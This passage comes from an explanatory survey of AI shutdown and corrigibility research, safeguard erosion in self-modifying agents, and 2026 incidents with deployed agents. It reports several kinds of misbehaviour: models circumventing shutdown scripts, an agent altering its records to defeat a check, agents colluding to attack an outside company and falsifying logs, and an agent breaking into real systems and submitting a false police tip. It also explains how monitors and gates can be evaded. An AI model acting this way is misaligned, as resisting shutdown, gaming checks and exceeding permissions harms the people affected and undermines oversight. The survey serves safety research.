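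Uncertainty may be necessary even if it is not enough. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analyzes a version in which the person first sends the robot a message about their preferences. If the person is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if some uncertainty remains.

### Learners that people interrupt

An agent can also learn to avoid its shutdown button by trial and error, without planning to protect itself. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in. If an interrupted trip earns nothing, a trip outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch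 the boxes.

Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Two standard methods both keep a running estimate *Q* of how much reward each action will eventually bring. After an action earns reward *r* and leads to a new situation *s*′, they move the estimate toward different targets:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ × the highest *Q* available in *s*′
- Sarsa: *r* + γ × the *Q* of the action actually taken in *s*′

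Here γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If a person forces the robot to stop in *s*′, Sarsa includes the forced stop in its estimate, while Q-learning uses the best action the robot could have taken. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's behavior rather than an event in its surroundings. They prove that Q-learning then eventually acts as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Sarsa doesn't, but it does after a small change to its update rule.

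Interrupting a learner every time the button is pressed could keep it from exploring enough to learn its task, so the proof requires the button to fail sometimes, with a probability that shrinks over time. For an idealized agent that can learn in a very wide range of environments, the proof uses a success probability of 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1) at step *t*. With natural logarithms, the button would still fail about 7 percent of the time after a million steps, which would be unacceptable for a chemical plant's shutdown valve tested once a year.

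A larger problem is that an agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to prepare for an interruption, maintain the button or put one in a successor. Orseau and Armstrong say that stops scheduled for 2 a.m. every night may need a completely different solution, since people would want the agent to leave its work in good order first. They were also unsure whether their result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behavior directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models.

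### No preference about how long to run

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes removing the preference that leads an agent to resist shutdown. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens from the agent's start until its shutdown. Such an agent prefers a good ten-minute run to a bad ten-minute run, but has no preference between any ten-minute run and any hour-long one.

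A lack of preference is more likely than exact indifference to survive a small change in the options. If an agent values finishing and stopping at exactly 10 each, adding 0.1 to the value of finishing makes it prefer finishing. But a person with no preference between two very different careers may still have none after one of them offers an extra $100 a year.

Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, produces an agent that maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each run length is. In the button example, disabling the button lowers the agent's utility by 1 in a run of any given length. Its only benefit is making a long run more likely, which the agent ignores, so it leaves the button alone.

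The main objection is that staying in operation is often useful. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind to collect coins on a small grid, where certain squares lengthened the game. The agents learned to choose randomly between short and long games and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each. Suppose the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 100. An ordinary agent picks the long game and gets 100, while one that picks at random averages 50.5. Both get a perfect score on the experiment's measure of usefulness, because it compares an agent only with the best possible play in a game of the same length.

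Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax" and doubts that it is justified without better evidence that agents would resist shutdown. Thornley maintains that agents with this limitation can be useful. The loss should be small where only people decide when a run ends, and large where the agent has to keep itself running, as a space probe does.

Successors pose a further difficulty. Thornley defines the shutdown problem with much the same requirements as *Corrigibility* does, but omits the one about successors. If an agent stops on command but a program it wrote keeps running, designers have to decide whether that counts as a short trajectory or a long one. An agent that ignores how long it runs should at least be unwilling to give up much to hide such a program, so people would find the program more easily.

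### An agent whose main goal is to be turned off

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes making shutdown the AI's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. Developers would put the off switch just out of reach. An AI too weak to reach the switch would do the work instead, while one capable enough to be dangerous would reach it and turn itself off.

The design puts one sandbox, a restricted computing environment, inside another. Developers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can. They deliberately make the inner one weak enough that any worrying ability provides a way out, and put the off switch between the two. If unrestricted internet access would be dangerous, for example, they could give the AI the address of a website that shuts it down when it visits. For skill at manipulating people, the way out could be solving puzzles about what others are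 thinking, which are easier than actual manipulation.

A capable AI may learn to avoid ordinary tripwires, but setting off this one is the AI's goal. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) makes a similar case, arguing that an AI able to escape human control would shut down rather than harm anyone.

Conitzer sets out four conditions under which developers would never create a dangerous AI:

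1. For every dangerous combination of abilities, a weaker combination is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test an AI between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
3. That AI escapes immediately and presses the switch.
4. The developers then stop building stronger AI.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong, and each could fail. Developers might overlook a dangerous ability, or a new model might be so much more capable than the last that they never get to test at the levels in between. After a shutdown, developers might be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, much as SOHO's controllers hurried into another recovery.

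The central objection, which goes back to Soares and colleagues, is that an AI that wants to be turned off but can't reach the switch has a reason to make people turn it off, by threats or by actual damage. Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem less serious than it looks. Conitzer proposes giving any AI capable of manipulating people an easier way to shut itself down, which works only if developers have foreseen the type of manipulation. The AI might also build other systems before it shuts down, to make sure that it stays off. And if it fails to get itself shut down for years while people come to depend on it, its eventual shutdown could itself be a disaster.

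### Which agents keep their goals

An agent that can rewrite itself could change its goal as well as its button. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied agents that can make any such change at any time. They found that what an agent changes depends on how it evaluates its future.

| Agent | Goal it uses to evaluate the future | Foresees how a rewrite will change its behavior? | Result |
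|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have by then | Not necessarily | Adopts a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its current goal | No | May damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its current goal | Yes | Makes only changes that serve its current goal |

In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and earns up to 1 point per move. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If each move counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the highest possible total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The hedonistic agent gets all 10 by making the replacement, and winning no longer affects its utility.

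Suppose the realistic agent expects to earn a total of 5 by playing properly. It foresees that after the rewrite it would have no reason to play well and might earn only 1, as measured by its current goal, so it keeps that goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that any realistic agent that starts with the best plan for its goal will change itself only in ways that serve that goal equally well, so designers do not have to add a penalty for self-modification.

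However, this agent preserves bad goals as reliably as good ones. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers specify the goal incorrectly and later try to change it, the agent will resist. The theorem also assumes that the agent already knows what each modification would do, and it does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

The theorem implies that goal preservation protects a safe mode only if the agent values it. Suppose an agent's current goal assigns −100 to a successor that keeps running after people press the shutdown button. If the chance of a press is 20 percent, leaving the button out lowers expected utility by 20 and saves only 0.1, so a realistic agent includes it. Now suppose engineers added the button as a separate program and the goal doesn't mention it. Leaving it out saves 0.1 and also removes a 20 percent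 risk of losing a task worth 10, so the agent leaves it out.

Utility indifference shows why the word "values" needs a precise meaning. The combined utility function contains a term for proper shutdown, and the agent would preserve that function, but the compensation cancels whatever the agent would lose by dropping the button. The robot in the off-switch game values its switch as a source of information, so it would keep the switch only while it expected to learn from the person. Conitzer's agent would keep a switch that it could use. Loosemore's strawberry-picking AI would keep its safe mode only if its goal gave it a reason to. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as an AI that wants to preserve the switch, and what the switch does, even when the AI can modify itself.

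A safe mode can be faulty even if the agent values it. If the Hitomi satellite had been an agent that valued its thruster settings as written, it would have resisted engineers' attempts to correct the sign errors in them. An agent would have to value people's ability to change the safe mode, and that is as hard to define as shutdown itself.

A safe mode attached from outside can still work if the agent can't reach it. But if the power switch is in a locked room, the designers need to know that the agent can't open the lock, persuade someone to open it, or move its work to another building.

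### Do trained systems pursue goals this consistently?

All these results assume that the agent always maximizes expected utility under a stable utility function. A trained neural network contains no explicit utility function, and may instead have a collection of habits and partial goals.

Thorstad makes the most detailed case that the shutdown arguments may not apply to such systems. An agent with several goals might care about finishing its task and also about doing what people ask. If defying a shutdown request lowers its payoff by 3, disabling the button in the first example is worth 9 − 3 = 6, less than the 8 the agent gets by keeping the button. The argument for resistance therefore needs a premise about which goals the agent has and how much each matters to it.

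A request can also change what an agent prefers. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI might prefer to continue until somebody objects, and then prefer to stop. Thornley's formal argument that agents will interfere with the button assumes that they care only about the results, not about whether they interfered, so it doesn't apply to an agent that cares about respecting requests.

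Other theorems rely on doubtful assumptions about training. Thorstad describes one, by Krakovna and Kramar, that treats every reward function consistent with an agent's training as equally likely to be the one it learned. If so, training an agent not to steal garden snakes would not make it less likely to steal an albino snake, because it has never seen one. Real models generalize much better than this. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects that what most variations of an agent's values would favor is little help in predicting what the agent will do.

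The experimental evidence is mixed. In a study Thorstad reviews, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When they were instructed to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behavior in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

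One added sentence would not make an agent with a fixed drive to finish comply. The models seem more likely to have been trying to reconcile conflicting instructions, although Grok 4's persistence is harder to explain that way. All of these models are now well behind the best, and no one would have been harmed if they had continued. The study therefore provides little evidence about a more capable system with more at stake.

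Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that an AI about to cause an existential catastrophe would be hard to shut down. The case against that claim is stronger than the case against ordinary shutdown resistance. An agent can disable a shutdown button without having a consistent lifelong goal. It only needs to notice, during one task, that a stop would prevent it from finishing and that it could avoid the stop. Conitzer gives the example of a language model trained to complete every objective it receives. If told to shut down first and work only if the shutdown fails, the model might still postpone the shutdown until the work was done.

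Inconsistency also removes some protection, because only the realistic agent reliably keeps its goal and any safe mode the goal includes. A system that does not foresee the effects of changing itself is closer to the ignorant agent, which can lose a safeguard without gaining anything.

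## AI agents that modify themselves: what happens to their safeguards

Since 2025, researchers have measured how safeguards weaken in AI agents that change themselves. Most of these agents keep notes, write their own tools or edit their own instructions, and the changes carry over into later tasks. A few also retrain the model they run on.

### Four routes to a weaker safeguard

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they get better at their work. The paper called this misevolution and looked for it in changes to four parts of the agent: the model's weights, its memory, its tools, and its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows for each task).

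The memory experiment used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a set of ordinary software repairs three times and summarized its experience as strategies for later use. When asked to write harmful programs, it refused 99.4 percent of requests without these strategies and 54.4 percent with them. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

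The agent's notes came from repairing software, and nobody had tampered with them. Its weights had not changed, so a developer who compared the model with a saved copy would have found no difference. Deleting the notes would bring back the refusals, but the agent would also lose what it had learned.

The workflow experiment had a similar result, with refusals falling from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. An automatic search for better ways to organize coding work had replaced a single step with three independent attempts and a final step that picked the best one. The final step of this harmless-looking workflow tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one.

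Models that updated their own weights by training on problems they had created became less safe as training went on, even when the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. One agent that operates a computer refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before it trained itself, but did neither afterward.

To test how agents handle tools they make themselves, the researchers gave them 25 pairs of tasks. An agent could write a tool for the first task and reuse it in the second, where a security flaw would matter. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in an average of 65.5 percent of the second tasks. In a separate test, the only part of the study that involved an attacker, agents had to decide whether to adopt software from the internet in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. The best model rejected only 7.3 percent of this software.

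The researchers tried a simple repair on each route.

| Route | Repair | Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Extra safety training | Safe answers | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Memory | Telling the agent that its memories are only for reference | Refusals | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | Telling the agent to assess outside software for safety | Malicious software rejected | 7.3% | 69.0% |
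| Workflow | Telling the final step to consider safety | Refusals | 5.6% | 13.1% |

All four helped, but none of the three agents that had changed themselves recovered its original level of safety.

The decline could also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent behaved steadily until somewhere between the 50th and 60th, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn good ratings, and its rate of unsafe decisions jumped.

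### The same problem in newer models

The models in that study, such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now well behind the best. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) used the newer Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. They also criticized the earlier work for comparing overall safety before and after agents modified themselves without tracing individual failures to specific modifications.

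Their agents were personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Each agent first did ordinary tasks and could revise its instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback. The researchers then froze it and gave it new tasks that it could complete safely. An otherwise identical agent that had never changed itself did the same tasks.

The self-modifying agents completed 47.2 percent of the new tasks, compared with 35.7 percent for the unchanged ones. They also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unchanged agents failed none. That contrast exaggerates the difference, because the researchers searched automatically for tests that only the self-modifying agent would fail. Across all the test versions the search tried, the self-modifying agents failed 32 percent and the unchanged ones 24 percent. Even this gap may be too large, since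 the search kept revising tests to make only the self-modifying agent fail. The experiment is good evidence that self-modification can cause these failures, but it does not show how often they would occur in ordinary use.

In some of the failures, an agent weakened its own safeguards. Agents treated a lesson about being thorough or quick as permission to skip a confirmation. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only if the caller asked, when it should have removed them by default. Changes to tools led to failures in 56 percent of tests, compared with 39 percent for changes to instructions and 37 percent for changes to memory.

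### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Other systems rewrite the program that runs the agent. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose *Goedel Machines* describes a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The program can even change the part of itself that searches for proofs.

Such proofs are out of reach for a practical AI agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats a loop:

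1. It picks an agent from an archive, favoring high scorers that have produced few new versions.
2. That agent reads the records of its own test runs and proposes an improvement.
3. It makes the improvement by editing its own code.
4. The system tests the new version on programming problems.
5. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems in a sample from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, up from 20 percent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The weights of the underlying model, the long-superseded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changed. The gains came from better editing tools and from procedures such as making several attempts and choosing the best.

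The researchers ran everything in isolated environments with time limits, kept a record of every change and found no harmful behavior. But the loop did not test for safety. A version that had lost a safeguard would still have joined the archive if it could edit code, and a high score would have made it more likely to produce further versions.

In another experiment, the researchers asked the system to fix an agent that sometimes reported using a tool when it had not. They scored each version with an automatic check that relied on markers in the agent's records. One version quickly earned a perfect score because it had changed its record-keeping so that the check had nothing to detect, but the fault remained. The agent had been instructed to leave the markers alone and could not see the checking code. This kind of cheating became more common when the researchers let agents see that code.

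### Erosion and removal by choice

A safeguard erodes when an agent weakens it as a side effect of some other change. This happened in the memory experiment, where the agent gained nothing by refusing fewer harmful requests. In removal by choice, an agent drops a safeguard because it expects to do better without it, for the kinds of reasons the shutdown-button arguments describe.

Accidental erosion of a safeguard is easier to detect than deliberate removal. An agent that has lost a safeguard by accident has no reason to hide the loss, so it will probably behave in a test much as it does at work. If the agent removed the safeguard on purpose, it might recognize the test and behave well until it is over. Restoring an earlier version may then fix the problem only temporarily, because the restored agent could remove the safeguard again.

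The Darwin Gödel Machine's disabled check falls somewhere in between. A comment in the edited code describes the change as a move to a more structured format, and the agent could not see how the check worked, so it may not have intended to defeat the check. However, it had ignored an explicit instruction, and the scoring system rewarded the result. Selection can therefore favor removing a safeguard even if no agent plans to remove it. Cheating increased when agents could read the check, which suggests that some of them were using what they knew about it.

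The misevolution study and *SEABench* are mainly evidence of erosion. They say little about whether a more capable agent would remove a safeguard deliberately.

### Can a gate keep bad changes out?

Developers can put a gate between a proposed change and the running agent, meaning an automatic check that accepts or rejects each new version. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no such gate can be perfect. Take any gate that always reaches a decision. Someone can write a new version that contains a copy of the gate, applies it to its own code and does the opposite of what the gate expects:

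- If the gate accepts it, it behaves badly.
- If the gate rejects it, it behaves well.

Either way, the gate is wrong. (A program can refer to its own code like this, by a classic theorem of computer science.) So no gate can both reject every change that fails to improve the agent and accept every change that does. A gate that decides partly at random cannot even be right at least two-thirds of the time on every proposal.

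Rejecting a good change is a much safer mistake than accepting a bad one, because it only misses an improvement. The theorem allows a gate that never accepts a bad change, provided that it sometimes rejects good ones.

The guarantees also return if the gate evaluates a fixed list of proposals with a limited test, but they then apply only to the test score. Suppose the gate tests each new version on its first 1,000 actions. Ten updates in a row could each improve those actions and make all later ones worse. The gate would correctly record ten improvements in the score while the agent got steadily worse. Moser and colleagues prove that such sequences of updates exist.

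*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every possible self-modifying program, whether a safety property that holds now will survive the next change. It adds that a second AI capable of supervising the first would be just as hard to certify, and so would a third AI supervising the second.

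The theorem applies to an algorithm that must give an answer for every program. Developers can instead reject any change they cannot verify, and a simple program can check a proof that it could never have found. Gumbau Mezquita fairly describes such restrictions as a loss of generality, but the theorem does not establish how much useful improvement would remain possible.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, puts numbers on the price for a gate that estimates from a change's features whether it is safe. Suppose that the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow two overlapping bell curves, whose averages are Δ standard deviations apart. If the gate accepts one unsafe change in a million, the share of safe changes it can accept is at most

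Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.000001) + Δ) = Φ(−4.753 + Δ),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. When Δ is 1, this is Φ(−3.753), or 0.000087. Out of a million safe changes, the gate accepts about 87. A gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe, and can prove half of them, accepts 500,000.

The figure of 87 depends heavily on how well the gate can tell the two groups apart, which Δ measures. The same formula gives about 3,000 when Δ is 2 and 40,000 when it is 3. Scrivens measured values of Δ below 0.1 in three physical control systems, which would put the figure below two.

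Scrivens gives an example of a proof-based gate that accepts new weights only if they are close enough to a version known to be safe. If that version has a safety margin *m*, and a change of one unit in the weights can reduce the margin by at most *L*, then any change smaller than *m*/*L* is safe. He tried this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and all 50 changes inside the limit passed. But "safe" meant only that a measure of the model's errors in predicting text had less than doubled, and *L* was an estimate. Defining a margin for refusing harmful requests is much harder.

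### Detecting a failure does not end it

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after a self-improving system has gone wrong. They had language models repeatedly edit small programs to make them cheaper to run. Each program had to check for permission before it acted.

One typical shortcut was to store the result of a permission check and reuse it until the permission's version number changed. The edited program passed every test. The researchers then added a rule that let someone else revoke the permission without changing that number. The edited program kept acting after the permission was revoked, while the original, which checked every time, still behaved correctly. Like the Lewis satellite's safe mode, the shortcut had been tested only under conditions that no longer applied.

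In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept selecting an unsafe program until the experiment ended, although its archive always contained a correct one. It was ranking programs by their old test scores. When the researchers retested the whole archive and continued from there, none of the 48 runs ended with a program that failed the standard safety tests. On separate tests with unfamiliar combinations of events, the number of unsafe programs fell from 25 to 3.

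Unsafe programs also survived because, when the current program and all its proposed replacements failed the tests, the system kept running the current one despite the detected fault. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared this rule with one under which the system goes back to an earlier program that passes the current tests, or pauses if there is none.

The pause is a simple safe mode, except that the system can try to repair itself without waiting for people. The researchers tested it in 24 runs by introducing a requirement that none of the stored programs met, including the original. In 23 runs, the first round of repairs produced a working program. The remaining run needed two rounds, and the pausing rule stopped all actions for one round, while the other rule let the faulty program continue.

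The same study provides the best evidence that safety and self-improvement can go together. In 288 runs with three other models, editing for efficiency with only partial tests at the start cut running costs by 60.9 percent, but only 193 runs ended with a fully correct program. With full tests from the start, all 288 runs did, and running costs still fell by 43.4 percent.

These results assume that the tests are right, and permission to open a file is much easier to define than harm. The models doing the editing also stayed the same throughout. Most of them are now old, and even GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest, is no longer among the best. A stronger editor is not necessarily safer, since GPT-5.6 Sol produced all 22 of the unsafe programs that were kept because of old scores.

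Other methods try to preserve safe behavior as a system changes. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) limits how far self-training can alter the part of a model that appears to produce safe behavior, and reports better results than explicit safety training. *SAHOO* (2026) measures how far a system has drifted and penalizes it for breaking stated constraints. Both depend on people first identifying the right part of the model or the right constraints.

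### A monitor the agent cannot edit

Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that a self-improving system could have an unmodifiable part that evaluates the rest and can halt it. This would restore the third assumption behind safe modes, that the machine cannot rewrite its fault monitors. An agent that writes code can edit any file it has permission to change. *SEA-Eval* (2026) therefore recommends enforcing limits through permissions and isolated environments, because safeguards inside the agent can degrade along with it. For example, the monitor could run on a separate computer that the agent has no password for.

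The protection covers some changes much better than others.

| What the agent does | Effect on a monitor outside its write access |
|---|---|
| Tries to edit the monitor's code or limits | The monitor stays intact |
| Changes the records that the monitor reads | The monitor works but has false or missing information |
| Writes notes that make it refuse less | The monitor can still block harmful actions that it recognizes |
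| Builds a tool with a hidden flaw | The monitor may miss the flaw until the tool runs |
| Starts a program on another computer | The monitor sees the program only if it also covers that computer |
| Learns what the monitor tends to miss | The monitor stays intact but catches less |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's disabled check is an example of the second row. The agent could not read or edit the check, but it wrote the records the check relied on. A safer monitor would collect its own evidence, for instance by having the computer that runs the tools record each use.

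Das and colleagues tested a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning and blocks its answer if a risk seems unresolved. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones when tested on reasoning from Kimi K2.5. It caught about 90 percent of the harmful answers that followed changes to instructions or memory, but only 55 percent of those that followed changes to tools. The agent's reasoning can look harmless when the flaw is inside a tool. The method also needs access to the full reasoning, which some companies hide.

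A monitor can also become outdated while its code stays the same. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that a robot's updated controller may go beyond what its safety guard was designed for, and that a revised reset routine may no longer return the robot to a safe starting position. People therefore need a way to update the monitor without giving the agent the same access.

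Designers may also be tempted to let the agent edit more. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the loop that selected and archived its versions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept the loop fixed because of limited computing power, and describe making it editable as a promising next step. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can edit the procedure by which they change themselves. A change to such a system can affect how it judges all later changes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that people must then recheck earlier guarantees.

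### What retesting would cost

Testing an agent after every change would catch much of the erosion of safeguards in these experiments. The amount of testing needed depends on how often the agent changes and how rare a failure the tests have to detect.

In the permission experiments, requiring every program to pass the current tests before it ran increased the number of tests by 23.1 percent. If each new version handled only one batch of work, testing cost more than the improvements saved. But with 100 batches per version and full tests from the start, the total cost, including tests, was 37 percent lower than for the original program.

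Rare failures are much more expensive to rule out. Suppose that a developer wants to be 95 percent confident that an agent fails fewer than one time in 1,000. If the agent passes *n* independent tests without a failure, *n* must satisfy

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which requires 2,995 tests. Repeating them after each of 80 changes, as many as in one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, takes about 240,000. For an agent that updates its memory after every task, the tests would be thousands of times as much work as the tasks.

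Developers could reduce the amount of testing by holding changes back and testing them in batches, perhaps once a day, with a small set of tests for urgent ones. The agent would then learn more slowly. If changes took effect before testing, one bad change could do harm before it was caught, as the customer-service agent's sudden decline illustrates.

The tests also need a fixed standard. Suppose that a gate accepts any change that lowers an agent's refusal rate by no more than 1 percent of its previous value. Starting from 99.4 percent, 80 such changes could bring the rate down to

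99.4 × 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 44.5 percent,

and every one of them would have passed. Comparing each version with the original would prevent this at almost no extra cost.

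## AI agents in service in 2026: restrictions, detection and halting

A space probe in serious trouble stops its task, enters a stable state and signals for help. In 2026, AI companies and a British government institute disclosed incidents in which AI agents ran into an obstacle or an unclear situation and carried on without asking anyone.

Most of these incidents happened in tests or inside the companies, some with the usual safeguards switched off, so they are weak evidence of how often a customer's agent behaves this way. But the agents reached real websites, companies and people, and in most cases the agents could have stopped.

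### Working around instead of stopping

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts unintended actions by Claude models into four categories. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and got around the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic called most of this "persistence", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, which the company notified.

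Persistence is hard to train away because users often want it. If a web page fails to load, a good assistant looks for the same information elsewhere. But the error can look much the same whether the page is missing or someone has deliberately blocked access, and the agent should stop only in the second case. Space probes don't face this problem, because a fault such as a stuck valve never means that a person has refused permission.

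The largest incident began in May at OpenAI, during tests of how well its agents could attack software. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe how agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to find out how the test was graded. Beforehand, one agent noted that attacking an outside company was beyond the intended scope, then reasoned: "task impossible. Peers doing it. We should continue." The agent treated the impossible task as a reason to continue, whereas for a probe it would be a good reason to enter safe mode.

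In a smaller case, an Australian asked a personal agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was canceling a reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the front of the list. The user had not asked for this and immediately told the agent to undo it, but the agent could not restore the reservation.

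In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations during security exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were misconfigured. Fortune (2026) reported that one model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's system, then stopped when it concluded that the system was not part of the exercise. An older model reached a similar conclusion about its own target but continued.

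Detecting a fault and responding to it are separate tasks. In a September assessment of these incidents, Anthropic described replaying part of one with clearer signs that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but still attacked. Anthropic thought such behavior was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

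The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar experience with Mythos 5, in tests that deliberately allowed internet access and omitted the safeguards used in Anthropic's general release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. In one, the agent pressed a volunteer to accept a harmful change to a software project, and according to Lu and Bengio, it kept pressing after the harm was known. They list "failure to stop or escalate" as a separate failure mode, which can come from the model's judgment, the software around it, or the lack of an outside control.

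### A false tip and a two-month delay

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. It then submitted the form.

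Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic thought the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. If so, this was not a case of persistence, because the model had met no restriction to work around and no signal to stop. An agent trained to halt at every obstacle could therefore have sent the same tip.

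The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police department called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

OpenAI staff saw some of the unauthorized communication in late May but did not recognize what it meant, and the tests continued until security monitoring prompted a wider investigation on July 19. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. None of the organizations in Anthropic's July incidents had noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them.

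A probe in safe mode changes its signal to indicate a fault. These agents raised no alarm, so people had to find the trouble in records of what looked like normal work. Records can also be false, since OpenAI's agents developed ways to make a log show one command when they had run another. About 7 percent of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale.

### Outside controls that stop the agent

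Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a safeguard much closer to a probe's safe mode. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious, checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, whether or not the agent agrees that anything is wrong.

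This classifier can be triggered only by the kinds of trouble its designers chose. The model that sent the false tip was supposed to have internet access and was not escaping, so a monitor for escapes would probably have let the tip through. Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the cases from its October report in tests, but it already knew about those cases.

The company also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. This cruder precaution works even against conduct that nobody has thought to monitor, because an agent cannot send a form to the police without a connection. But it makes the tests less like real work, where agents do use the internet, and it does not restrict agents that customers are running.

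Lu and Bengio propose a monitor that an agent would find hard to notice. It receives copies of the agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel, never writes anything the agent can read, and reports to a separate person or control system. This monitor is harder to game than one that argues with the agent. But because it only watches, something else has to stop the agent, and a harmful action may be finished by then. They therefore also propose separate controls to check consequential actions before they run.

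Good results in a company's own tests are no reason to drop these outside controls, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real work. Anthropic ran into this problem in 2025 with Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the false tip. According to Anthropic documentation quoted in Willison (2025), the company chose not to report full results from one set of tests because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

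### What the law means by a halt

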